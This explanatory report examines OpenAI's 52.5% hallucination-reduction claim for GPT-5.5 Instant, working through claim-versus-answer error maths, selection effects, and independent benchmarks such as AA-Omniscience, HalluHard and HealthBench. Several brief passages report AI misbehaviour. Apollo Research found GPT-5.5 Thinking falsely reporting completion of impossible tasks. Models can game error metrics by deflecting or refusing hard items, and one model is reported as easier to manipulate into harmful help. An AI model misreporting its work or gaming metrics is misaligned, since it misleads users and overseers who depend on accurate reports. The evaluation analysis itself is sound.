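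OpenAI does not report how often the models abstained. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing when they score only correct answers. Counting only false claims has the opposite problem, because a model can lower its error rate by replacing "the limit is 4 grams" with "ask your pharmacist about the limit". Sometimes that is the better answer, but if the model does it too often, its answers become less useful while its hallucination figures improve. The number of correct claims per answer, which OpenAI published for GPT-5, would help show whether this happened.

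### Why the error rate fell

In the announcement, OpenAI offered two partial explanations for the reduction, describing GPT-5.5 Instant as "a generally smarter model" and as better at deciding when to search the web. Both could plausibly reduce false claims, but OpenAI did not say how much either contributed to the 52.5%. The card's description of the training data covers public, licensed and user-provided material in general terms and does not mention hallucinations.

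OpenAI had disclosed somewhat more about how it trained GPT-5. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the models to browse effectively for current information and to make fewer errors when relying on what they had learned. It gave no comparable account in May, so it is unclear whether it changed its training methods or most of the gain came from a stronger underlying model.

The amount of reasoning is another possible cause. GPT-5.5 Instant runs in ChatGPT at a low reasoning effort, but OpenAI used a higher setting for its cybersecurity tests to find the model's maximum capability. The card doesn't give the setting for the hallucination test. If OpenAI used a higher one there too, ChatGPT users would probably see a smaller improvement, but there is no sign that it did.

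If the reduction comes from better searching, it depends on search being available and on good pages existing. If it comes from the model's own knowledge, it would also help applications without web access. If the model has become more cautious, users should see more answers that refer them elsewhere.

### How the press reported the figures

News coverage generally attributed the figures to OpenAI. The Verge (2026) presented them as a company claim based on "internal evaluations", mentioned the restriction to high-stakes prompts, and referred readers to the system card for the method. Axios also attributed both percentages to OpenAI and treated accuracy as one of several changes, alongside more personalization and "fewer gratuitous emoji".

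Shorter accounts left out some of the detail. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* attributed the numbers to internal testing in its text but stated the improvement as a fact in its headline. It also credited the 52.5% to "GPT-5.5", which is the name of the Thinking model, and did not mention high-stakes prompts alongside the figure. The headline of van Weelie's (2026) news note, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*, gave the figure as "52.5% fewer hallucinations" without limiting it to high-stakes prompts, though the text below mentioned them.

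The shortened version is a much stronger claim. OpenAI reported a smaller reduction even on its own user-flagged set and had warned that none of the sets measures average use.

### How much weight an internal test deserves

There are good reasons to take OpenAI's result seriously. The company can see real conversations that outside researchers can't, including ones in which users complained about an error. Public test questions are often shorter and tidier than what people type into a chatbot, and they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI also reported improvements on all three sets, the largest over 50%. Chance is a less convincing explanation for that than for a small gain on one set.

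OpenAI also publishes unflattering results. In the same card, it reported that acceptable answers in its gore test had fallen from 87% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 70% with GPT-5.5 Instant, and that the new model was easier to manipulate into giving harmful help. In April, it reported an improvement of only 3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. If OpenAI had adjusted its tests until they produced impressive numbers, it would probably have avoided these results.

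The results call for caution even if OpenAI reported them honestly, because OpenAI chose the prompts, the grader and the figures for the announcement, and outsiders can't repeat the test. OpenAI also describes the test as a "research signal over time", which suggests that its researchers look at the results while they develop new models. If they repeatedly keep the changes that improve the score, scores on this test can rise more than the models' general factual accuracy does, even if nobody trains a model on the test prompts.

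OpenAI's other internal tests show that a comparison can depend heavily on the version of the test. On hateful content, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.904 in the May card and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827, where 1 is perfect. In August, OpenAI reported 1.000 for both models. The difference in May was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The hallucination result comes from a different test and is a much larger relative change, so these scores are no reason to expect it to disappear, but they are a reason to doubt that the 52.5% figure is accurate to the decimal place.

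GPT-5.5 Instant probably made fewer false claims than its predecessor on prompts like these. The evidence gives much weaker support for the specific figure of 52.5% and almost no information about which errors remain.

The figure also applies only to the version that OpenAI released on 5 May. The company updated GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name later that month and again in June, and its August card lists the three versions separately. Paying users could compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on their own questions until early August, when OpenAI was due to retire GPT-5.3 Instant, but after the first update they were no longer using the version that OpenAI had tested.

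## What a 52.5% reduction means for a single answer

The 52.5% figure is a reduction in false claims, not in answers that contain them. The chance that an answer contains a false claim depends on how many claims it makes, how often claims are false and whether false claims tend to occur together. The starting error rates of 4% and 15% used here are illustrations, not OpenAI's results.

### From claims to answers

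Let p be the chance that a claim is false and n the number of claims in the answer. If errors are independent, so that one false claim makes the others no more or less likely to be false, the chance that every claim is true is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to a 52.5% reduction from each starting rate.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of an error when p falls from 4% to 1.9% | Chance of an error when p falls from 15% to 7.1% |
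|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% → 1.9% | 15% → 7.1% |
| 7 | 25% → 13% | 68% → 40% |
| 20 | 56% → 32% | 96% → 77% |
| 35 | 76% → 49% | over 99% → 92% |

For answers with 20 claims, the share containing at least one false claim falls by 43% at the lower starting rate but by only 20% at the higher one. At the higher rate, the average number of false claims per answer drops from 3 to 1.4, but about three answers in four still contain a mistake, because an answer that goes from three false claims to one still counts as faulty.

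Seven claims is a realistic number for an ordinary ChatGPT answer. In its August 2025 test, OpenAI counted 5.9 to 7.7 correct claims per answer, depending on the model. Including false claims, the total was 6.5 to 8.8. Long factual texts contain many more. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked had about 35 facts each.

The relevant row depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone who only wants to know the maximum dose of a drug relies on one claim, and if that claim is typical, the risk falls from 4% to 1.9%. But if a user copies an entire answer into a letter to a landlord, they rely on every claim in it.

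The formula can also convert an answer-level error rate into a claim-level one. OpenAI reported that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers had errors with search on, and added that error rates for claims are "far lower" because most answers contain many claims. For an answer with eight independent claims, 6.1% corresponds to a claim-level rate of about 0.8%. That is in line with the rates below 1% that OpenAI gave for five subject areas in the system card, but the comparison is rough because the card's response-level rate counted only major errors.

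### When errors cluster

Errors are rarely independent. If a user asks about inheritance tax and the answer applies the wrong country's rules, the threshold, rate and filing deadline may all be wrong.

At a given rate of false claims, fewer answers contain errors when the errors are clustered. For example, 1,000 answers with 20 claims each contain 800 false claims if 4% of the claims are false. If these all come from 100 questions the model misunderstood, with eight in each answer, only 10% of the answers contain an error, compared with 56% if the errors were independent.

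A newer model with a rate of 1.9% makes 380 false claims, a 52.5% reduction that could happen in two ways. The model might misunderstand fewer questions but still make eight false claims each time it does. The share of faulty answers would then fall by the same 52.5%, from 10% to about 4.8%. Or it might misunderstand the same 100 questions but make about four false claims in each answer instead of eight, and the share of faulty answers would not fall at all.

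Differences in question difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose the older model gets 1% of claims wrong on half the questions and 7% on the other half, which is again 4% on average. With 20 claims per answer, 18% of answers to the easy questions and 77% of answers to the hard ones contain an error. If both claim error rates fall by 52.5%, these shares fall to 9% and 49%. The average over all questions falls from 47% to 29%, but no user faces that average risk. A person with a hard question still has about an even chance of getting a faulty answer, and probably can't tell that the question is hard.

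### GPT-5.5 Thinking's 23% and 3%

For example, GPT-5.5 Thinking improved much more per claim than per answer. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" but that its answers contained errors only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each answer.

OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, suggests that the ambiguous 23% is a fall in the error rate, not a rise in the share of correct claims. It described results on the same kind of prompts more clearly: GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors.

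The 23% is also more likely to be a fall in the error rate, because a 23% rise in the share of correct claims would probably require much longer answers. If 75% of GPT-5.4's claims had been correct, such a rise would take the share to about 92%. For the share of faulty answers to fall by only 3%, an answer with seven independent claims would then have to grow to about 23 claims. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.5's answers grew that much. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, their average length rose only from 2,275 to 2,313 characters.

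A 23% fall in the error rate requires a much smaller increase in claims per answer. If the older model makes 20 claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, 64% of its answers contain an error. If the newer model makes 25 claims and gets 3.85% wrong, 62.5% of its answers contain an error, a relative reduction of just under 3%. A 25% increase in claims is still more than the HealthBench lengths suggest, but the flagged conversations cover other subjects, and clustering may account for part of the gap.

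In this example, both models make about one false claim per answer, but the newer one makes 24 correct claims instead of 19. The risk of a mistake is almost the same. The five extra correct claims make the answer better only if the user needed them, and the response-level rate does not count them.

GPT-5.4's smaller gap between the reduction in false claims and the reduction in faulty answers can occur without longer answers. If every answer has 20 independent claims and the rate of false claims falls by about 33%, from 8% to 5.4%, the share of answers with at least one false claim falls from 81% to 67%, a reduction of about 17%.

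It seems unlikely that longer answers cancelled out the improvement in GPT-5.5 Instant too. With a starting error rate of 4% and independent errors, the new model would have to make slightly more than twice as many claims per answer for the share of faulty answers to stay the same. A very high starting error rate or strong clustering of errors could still have kept the fall in faulty answers well below 52.5%.

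### Fewer false claims, or a smaller share of them?

The 52.5% is most likely a fall in the rate of hallucinated claims, which is what OpenAI measured, according to the system card. OpenAI's announcement of "fewer hallucinated claims" sounds like a fall in the count. The difference matters little if both models make the same number of claims, but it could matter a lot if one writes much shorter answers.

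Some reports suggest that GPT-5.5 Instant gives shorter answers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model*, the model makes the same point with about 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines. These figures come from a single pair of sample answers, not an average over many. In the Malay edition of its announcement, OpenAI gives them in a caption under the two answers, which respond to a user who wants a talkative coworker to "quit yapping".

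That example is a poor guide to medical or legal answers because it consists mostly of suggested phrases and contains almost no facts to check. OpenAI also concedes in the caption that GPT-5.3 Instant's longer answer was more complete. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as "tighter" in general but doesn't give an average length.

If answers were 30.2% shorter on average, and the number of claims fell in proportion to the number of words, the two readings would give very different results. If the 52.5% is a reduction in the rate of false claims, the number of false claims per answer would be 0.475 × 0.698 = 0.33 of the old number, a fall of 67%. If it is a reduction in the count, the number of false claims per word would be 0.475 / 0.698 = 0.68 of the old number, a fall of only 32%, and a good part of the reported improvement would come from making fewer claims.

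On the tests for which OpenAI did publish average lengths, answers got longer. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 1,922 characters on HealthBench, 11% more than GPT-5.3 Instant's 1,724. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, the average rose 21%, from 2,285 to 2,775. It also rose on the two other versions. GPT-5.3 Instant's answers had been unusually short, though. GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant both averaged more than 2,100 characters on the main test.

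The next table shows what a 52.5% reduction would mean at each of these lengths, again assuming that the number of claims is proportional to length.

| Change in answer length | Fall in false claims per answer, if 52.5% is a rate | Fall in the error rate, if 52.5% is a count |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter (the coworker example) | 67% | 32% |
| No change | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 11% longer (HealthBench) | 47% | 57% |
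| 21% longer (HealthBench Professional) | 42% | 61% |

Shorter answers probably don't explain the improvement on medical questions. Even with answers 21% longer, each would contain about two fifths fewer false claims. No comparable information is available about the length of legal and financial answers.

The assumption that shorter answers contain fewer claims may also be wrong. Removing emoji, headings and follow-up questions shortens an answer without removing any claims. If GPT-5.5 Instant cut only such material, its answers would contain as many claims as before, and the reduction would be 52.5% on either reading. HealthBench lengths are also an unreliable measure of the number of claims, because 200 more characters could contain three new claims or one long caveat.

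### Conversations chosen because a model failed

A language model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. If researchers collect conversations in which a model went wrong, some will involve questions it usually gets wrong, and others will involve questions it usually gets right. On a second attempt, it will answer many of the latter correctly. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group selected for extreme results tends to have less extreme results when measured again.

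The effect can be large. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving a faulty answer to each of 200 hard questions and a 10% chance for each of 800 easy ones. In the first round it gives 240 faulty answers, 160 to hard questions and 80 to easy ones. If users flag all 240 and the same model tries those questions again, it should give about 136 faulty answers (128 to hard questions and 8 to easy ones). That is 43% fewer, although the model hasn't changed.

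Of OpenAI's three sets of prompts, the user-flagged set is the most exposed to this problem because it consists of reported failures. The high-stakes set is exposed only if OpenAI chose its prompts in a similar way. The reported reduction was smaller on the user-flagged set, at 37.3%, so there is no sign that selecting failures inflated results enough to explain the 52.5% figure.

Running the old model again as well fixes this problem. In the example, it would give 136 faulty answers on its second attempt, and so would a new model with the same strengths and weaknesses, so the apparent improvement would disappear. OpenAI probably did this in May. It compared both models on each set of prompts, and it notes in the card that values for earlier models come from "the latest versions of those models", which implies that it ran them again instead of using the answers that users had originally flagged.

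OpenAI explicitly used this kind of control in other tests. For the April card, it took its own staff's unfinished coding sessions and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue them from the same point. With ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it replaced the final answer with a new one and measured how often the models broke its rules or were deceptive. These rates differed between GPT-5.4 Thinking's new answers and its original ones, even though OpenAI had chosen the conversations to be broadly representative, not because they contained errors. Researchers can't recreate every condition of the original conversation, so comparing a new model's fresh answers with an old model's recorded ones is unreliable even without regression to the mean.

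Removing personal details from conversations may also distort the results. Results from the deception test suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details was producing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other, and said it would investigate. The user-flagged conversations also had personal details removed. OpenAI doesn't mention this problem for the hallucination test, but if false alarms affected the two models unequally there, re-running both would not fix it.

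Even after the old model is re-run, a new model that makes its mistakes on different questions still has an advantage. If the new model also found 200 of the 1,000 questions hard, but a random 200 instead of the same ones, it would give faulty answers to about 24% of the flagged questions, or 58 of them, against 136 for the old model. It would appear 58% better despite being just as error-prone over all 1,000. Successive models from one company surely share many weaknesses, so the real bias should be much smaller.

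OpenAI could measure this effect by collecting conversations that users of the new model had flagged and running both models on those too. If the old model did better there, part of the new model's advantage on the first set would come from how OpenAI chose the questions. A sample chosen without regard to either model's errors would avoid the problem. The factuality-heavy set is probably the closest to that, which is another reason a percentage for it would have been useful.

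### A wrong year and a wrong dose

A wrong dose and a wrong year count equally in a claim-level rate, so the rate can fall by half while the dangerous errors remain.

The table shows two hypothetical ways false claims could fall from 40 to 19 per 1,000. A dangerous claim is one that could seriously harm someone who acts on it.

| False claims per 1,000 | Older model | Newer model, only minor errors fall | Newer model, both kinds fall |
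|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Minor | 32 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 40 | 19 | 19 |
| Weighted total (dangerous errors count ten times) | 112 | 91 | 55 |

OpenAI would report a 52.5% reduction in both cases. But if only minor errors become less common, an answer with 20 independent claims has a 15% chance of containing a dangerous error with either model. The chance that it contains any error falls from 56% to 32%, so users could easily conclude that the newer model is safer when the risk they care about most hasn't changed.

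If one dangerous error counts as much as ten minor ones, the weighted total falls by 19% when only minor errors disappear and by 51% when both kinds fall. The weight of ten is arbitrary. With a weight of 100, the total falls by less than 3% if the dangerous errors remain. Any such score depends on someone's judgement of how many wrong years are as bad as one wrong dose, so reporting the two kinds of error separately would be more informative.

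OpenAI's August 2025 results offer some reassurance that major errors are no harder to reduce than minor ones. GPT-4o made about one false claim per answer, but OpenAI found a major error in only 20.6% of its answers, so most of its false claims were either minor or concentrated in a few bad answers. From o3 to GPT-5's Thinking model, false claims per answer fell by about 70%, while the share of answers with a major error fell by 78%. For the fast models, false claims per answer fell by 38% and the share of answers with a major error by 44%.

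Those results come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an earlier generation of models, and OpenAI does not define "major" in the card. A grader could reasonably call an error major because it makes the main point of an answer wrong, even if it would harm nobody. A small dosing mistake near the end of a long, otherwise correct answer might not be graded as major, even though it could cause harm.

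Severity also depends on the user's situation. A wrong year matters little in the history of a drug, but in an answer about the deadline for a lawsuit it can cause someone to lose the right to sue. The paracetamol limit of 4 grams a day is correct for most healthy adults but may be too high for someone with liver disease. A grader can judge such errors properly only if the user has mentioned the circumstances that make them dangerous.

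## Independent tests of whether the models admit what they do not know

OpenAI does not report how often GPT-5.5 Instant abstains when it can't answer a question. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this for many models with a test called AA-Omniscience. In April 2026 the company reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This does not necessarily contradict the reported 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant, because the two figures measure different things in different models.

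### How AA-Omniscience works

The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy, according to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Each question has one short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know, such as the county of a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court.

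The tested model has no web access and is instructed to give only the answer, or to say that it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The three scores are

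accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. It leaves out correct answers, so a model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and the last one wrong would have a rate of 100%.

The index deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and had an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was slightly more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

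### GPT-5.5 Thinking's results in spring 2026

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The news article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported almost the same hallucination rate, 85.5%, one setting lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50%.

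The table converts these results into answers to 100 typical questions, rounded to whole numbers. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. Gemini's 55% accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis' March results, and Opus 4.7's 46% follows from its index score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
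|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% | 33 |

GPT-5.5 Thinking failed to get 43 questions right and gave wrong answers to 37 of them (86%). Opus 4.7 got 11 fewer questions right but gave 17 fewer wrong answers.

Leaving aside partly correct answers, 37 of the 94 answers GPT-5.5 Thinking gave were wrong. That is 39%, well below its 86% hallucination rate. The share of wrong answers was 30% for Opus 4.7 and 29% for Gemini, so GPT-5.5 Thinking still does worst, but by much less than on hallucination rate.

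The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, GPT-5.5 Thinking comes first. With a penalty of half a point, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible change to the index, it comes second, just ahead of Opus 4.7. If a wrong answer loses three points, GPT-5.5 Thinking scores −54, against −14 for Opus 4.7 and −11 for Gemini. A wrong drug dose surely deserves a heavy penalty, but a wrong answer that the user will check anyway may waste only a minute.

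The test may exaggerate how confident the model would sound in an ordinary chat. The model must give only the answer, so it has little room to express doubt. The instructions also don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that is 40% sure can't calculate whether to guess. But the other two models had the same instructions and gave far fewer wrong answers to the questions they couldn't get right. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions written with GPT-5 might suit the GPT-5 family, which would make OpenAI's models look better.

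A programming test provides similar evidence. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 Thinking falsely reported completing an impossible task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

### Why the 86% and the 52.5% can both be right

OpenAI measured the 52.5% reduction on GPT-5.5 Instant, not GPT-5.5 Thinking. It also tested full answers to user-style prompts. Such answers usually contain many easy claims, whereas each AA-Omniscience question requires one difficult fact. GPT-5's Thinking model likewise had a far higher error rate on SimpleQA's short questions than in the biographies it wrote. Artificial Analysis also gives the models no web access, while ChatGPT can look up answers online.

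Even on the same questions, a model could make half as many errors and still have a hallucination rate of 86%. Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gives 60 wrong answers and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 60/70, or 86%. A newer model gets 65 right, gives 30 wrong answers and abstains on 5, for a rate of 30/35, also 86%. The newer model gets more questions right, but it is no more likely to abstain on those it doesn't get right.

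Something like this happened between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 Thinking. The index rose by 14 points, and Artificial Analysis attributes most of the gain to better knowledge, with only a modest improvement in the hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 Instant may have improved in the same way. If so, its users would see fewer errors, but most of the remaining errors would be confident guesses.

There seems to be no published outside test of hallucinations in GPT-5.5 Instant. Artificial Analysis covers two versions of the model, in *GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026)* and *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)*, but its written summaries give no AA-Omniscience score for either. The results for GPT-5.5 Thinking are a poor substitute because the two models differ considerably in ability. Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026)* (2026) lists Instant at 41.8 on Artificial Analysis's general index, on which GPT-5.5 Thinking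 scored 60 in April.

### Newer models on AA-Omniscience

The spring results no longer describe the best models. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44, more than twice GPT-5.5 Thinking's score, according to Artificial Analysis. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the new scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

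On the new set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index implies that it gets about 22 of 100 questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is only 11%. It gets about 59 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and abstains or gives a partly correct answer on the other 36.

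A model can now know a great deal and still rarely guess, but not every leading model behaves this way. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new set, at 4%. But a low rate is not impressive by itself. In September the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably abstained on almost everything it didn't know.

### Legal and medical conversations

AA-Omniscience does not closely resemble a typical conversation with ChatGPT, in which a person asks an open question, gets a long answer and then asks about something in it. The HalluHard test (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question.

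Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge extracts claims from the answers and searches for the cited sources, which it reads in full where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. These are some of the rates, in per cent of the claims checked:

| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
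|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 52.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 46.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 |

The rates are high partly because a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. For example, a model may state the correct dose of a drug but cite a guideline that doesn't mention that dose. The dose would not count as an error in OpenAI's test. The 92.8% is therefore not the share of GPT-5's medical claims that were false.

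With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 22% lower than GPT-5's on medical guidelines and 12% lower on legal cases. This is independent evidence that OpenAI's newer models hallucinate less, although the reductions are much smaller than 52.5% and are for an earlier pair of models.

Reasoning made a larger difference on legal cases. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, a reduction of 38%. The rate was 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort, so more reasoning didn't always help. If GPT-5.3 Instant did no reasoning before it answered, the move to low effort in GPT-5.5 Instant could account for much of the 52.5% reduction.

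Hallucinations in answers about legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers also became more common as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. A user who asks a follow-up question to check an answer may therefore get the same false reference again.

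The judge is reasonably reliable, at least on research papers. Its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. But this check covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, none from the legal or medical questions.

### When models abstain

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers they had invented and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The researchers think this is because obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones don't appear at all.

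A model that rejects imaginary court cases or drugs might still guess at the details of a real but little-known judgment, so a developer who tests only with imaginary examples could be wrongly reassured.

The experiment also gave mixed evidence on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes models less willing to abstain. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning on than with it off, especially on obscure items, while models from the Chinese company DeepSeek tended to abstain less often with it on. The effect evidently depends on how a developer trains its model, so neither result reliably predicts how GPT-5.5 Instant would behave.

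### When models search

In ChatGPT, a model that doesn't know something can search instead of abstaining, and OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested the same decision in five older and mostly smaller models.

They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, and every question included "Not enough information" as an option. Half test general knowledge, and the models got at least 98.5% of these right without searching. The other half concern facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which are probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

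OpenAI's GPT-5 mini searched on about 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Its accuracy on the news questions rose from 37% without search to 83% with search available. xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched about as selectively, and its accuracy rose from 24% to 83%. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. On most of the news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information".

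The wording of a question affected whether the models searched. When a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent", GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time, compared with 82% when it didn't. For Grok 4 Fast the figures were 99% and 77%. Many important questions contain no such hint, such as "How long do I have to appeal?", even if the deadline changed last month.

The study has serious limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They ran each question only once per setting, and faults in their software made the search behaviour of two models impossible to interpret. Every model except GPT-5 mini received an instruction to search only for current or obscure information. Some news questions could also be guessed. Without search, GPT-5 mini answered about half of them and got 72% of those right.

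For medical and legal use, a bigger limitation of the test is that its questions were either very easy or too recent for the models to have learned the answers. Deciding whether to search is harder when a model has learned an outdated dose limit or only part of a statute, and it may then answer without searching.

### How much searching helps

On HalluHard, search reduced hallucinations much more for questions about medical guidelines than for those about legal cases. On medical guidelines, it cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate by about a third and Claude Opus 4.5's by about two thirds. On legal cases, it cut Opus 4.5's rate by about a quarter but did not reduce GPT-5.2 Thinking's.

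The results on research papers suggest one reason. With search, the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the share with content the source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. The model usually found a real paper but often got its contents wrong. Many papers were available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A user who only checks that the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

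Google's FACTS test has separate parts for memory and search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports these scores, in per cent:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of search. But the gap between the best and worst of these models is 46 points when they answer from memory and 11 when they can search. A ranking based on memory, such as AA-Omniscience, may therefore be a fairly poor guide to which model is most accurate with search.

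A model must also report accurately what a document says, whether it found the page itself or a user uploaded a contract or medical report. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools to businesses, tests this by asking models to summarise articles. It calculates each model's hallucination rate only from the articles the model summarises. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the share that each model summarised. Part of FACTS also tests answers based on a supplied document, and on this part GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%.

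OpenAI's test checks claims against the web, so it is less suited to finding errors about a private document. If a tenant uploads a lease and asks about the notice period, the answer "two months" may be true of most leases but not of theirs. A grader with access only to the answer and the web could easily mark it correct.

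## Medical questions: test scores and studies with patients

OpenAI's 52.5% figure covers medicine, law and finance together, but the company also publishes separate health scores from two benchmarks. HealthBench tests models on realistic health conversations, and HealthBench Professional tests them on the questions clinicians ask. Doctors write criteria that a good answer should meet for each conversation, and a language model grades answers against them. For the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, an answer might earn points for mentioning the risk of bleeding, asking about liver disease and explaining that black stools need urgent attention.

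### HealthBench scores and the length adjustment

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer could raise the score just by making its model wordier. In the May system card, OpenAI corrects for this:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (L − 2,000) / 500

Here L is the length of the answer in characters and k is the penalty for every 500 characters above 2,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, k is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness.

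GPT-5.5 Instant had a raw score of 40.7 on HealthBench Professional, with answers averaging 2,775 characters. The adjustment subtracts 1.47 × 775/500 = 2.3 points, leaving 38.4. The table gives adjusted scores from the May and August cards. In the August card, OpenAI introduced the successors GPT-5.6 Sol (for Plus and Pro users) and GPT-5.6 Luna (for free and Go users). Hard and Consensus are other versions of HealthBench.

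| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on HealthBench and 5.5 points higher on HealthBench Professional. Much of this improvement reversed a decline in GPT-5.3 Instant's scores. GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.8 points higher on HealthBench Professional than GPT-5.1 Instant, which was released about six months earlier.

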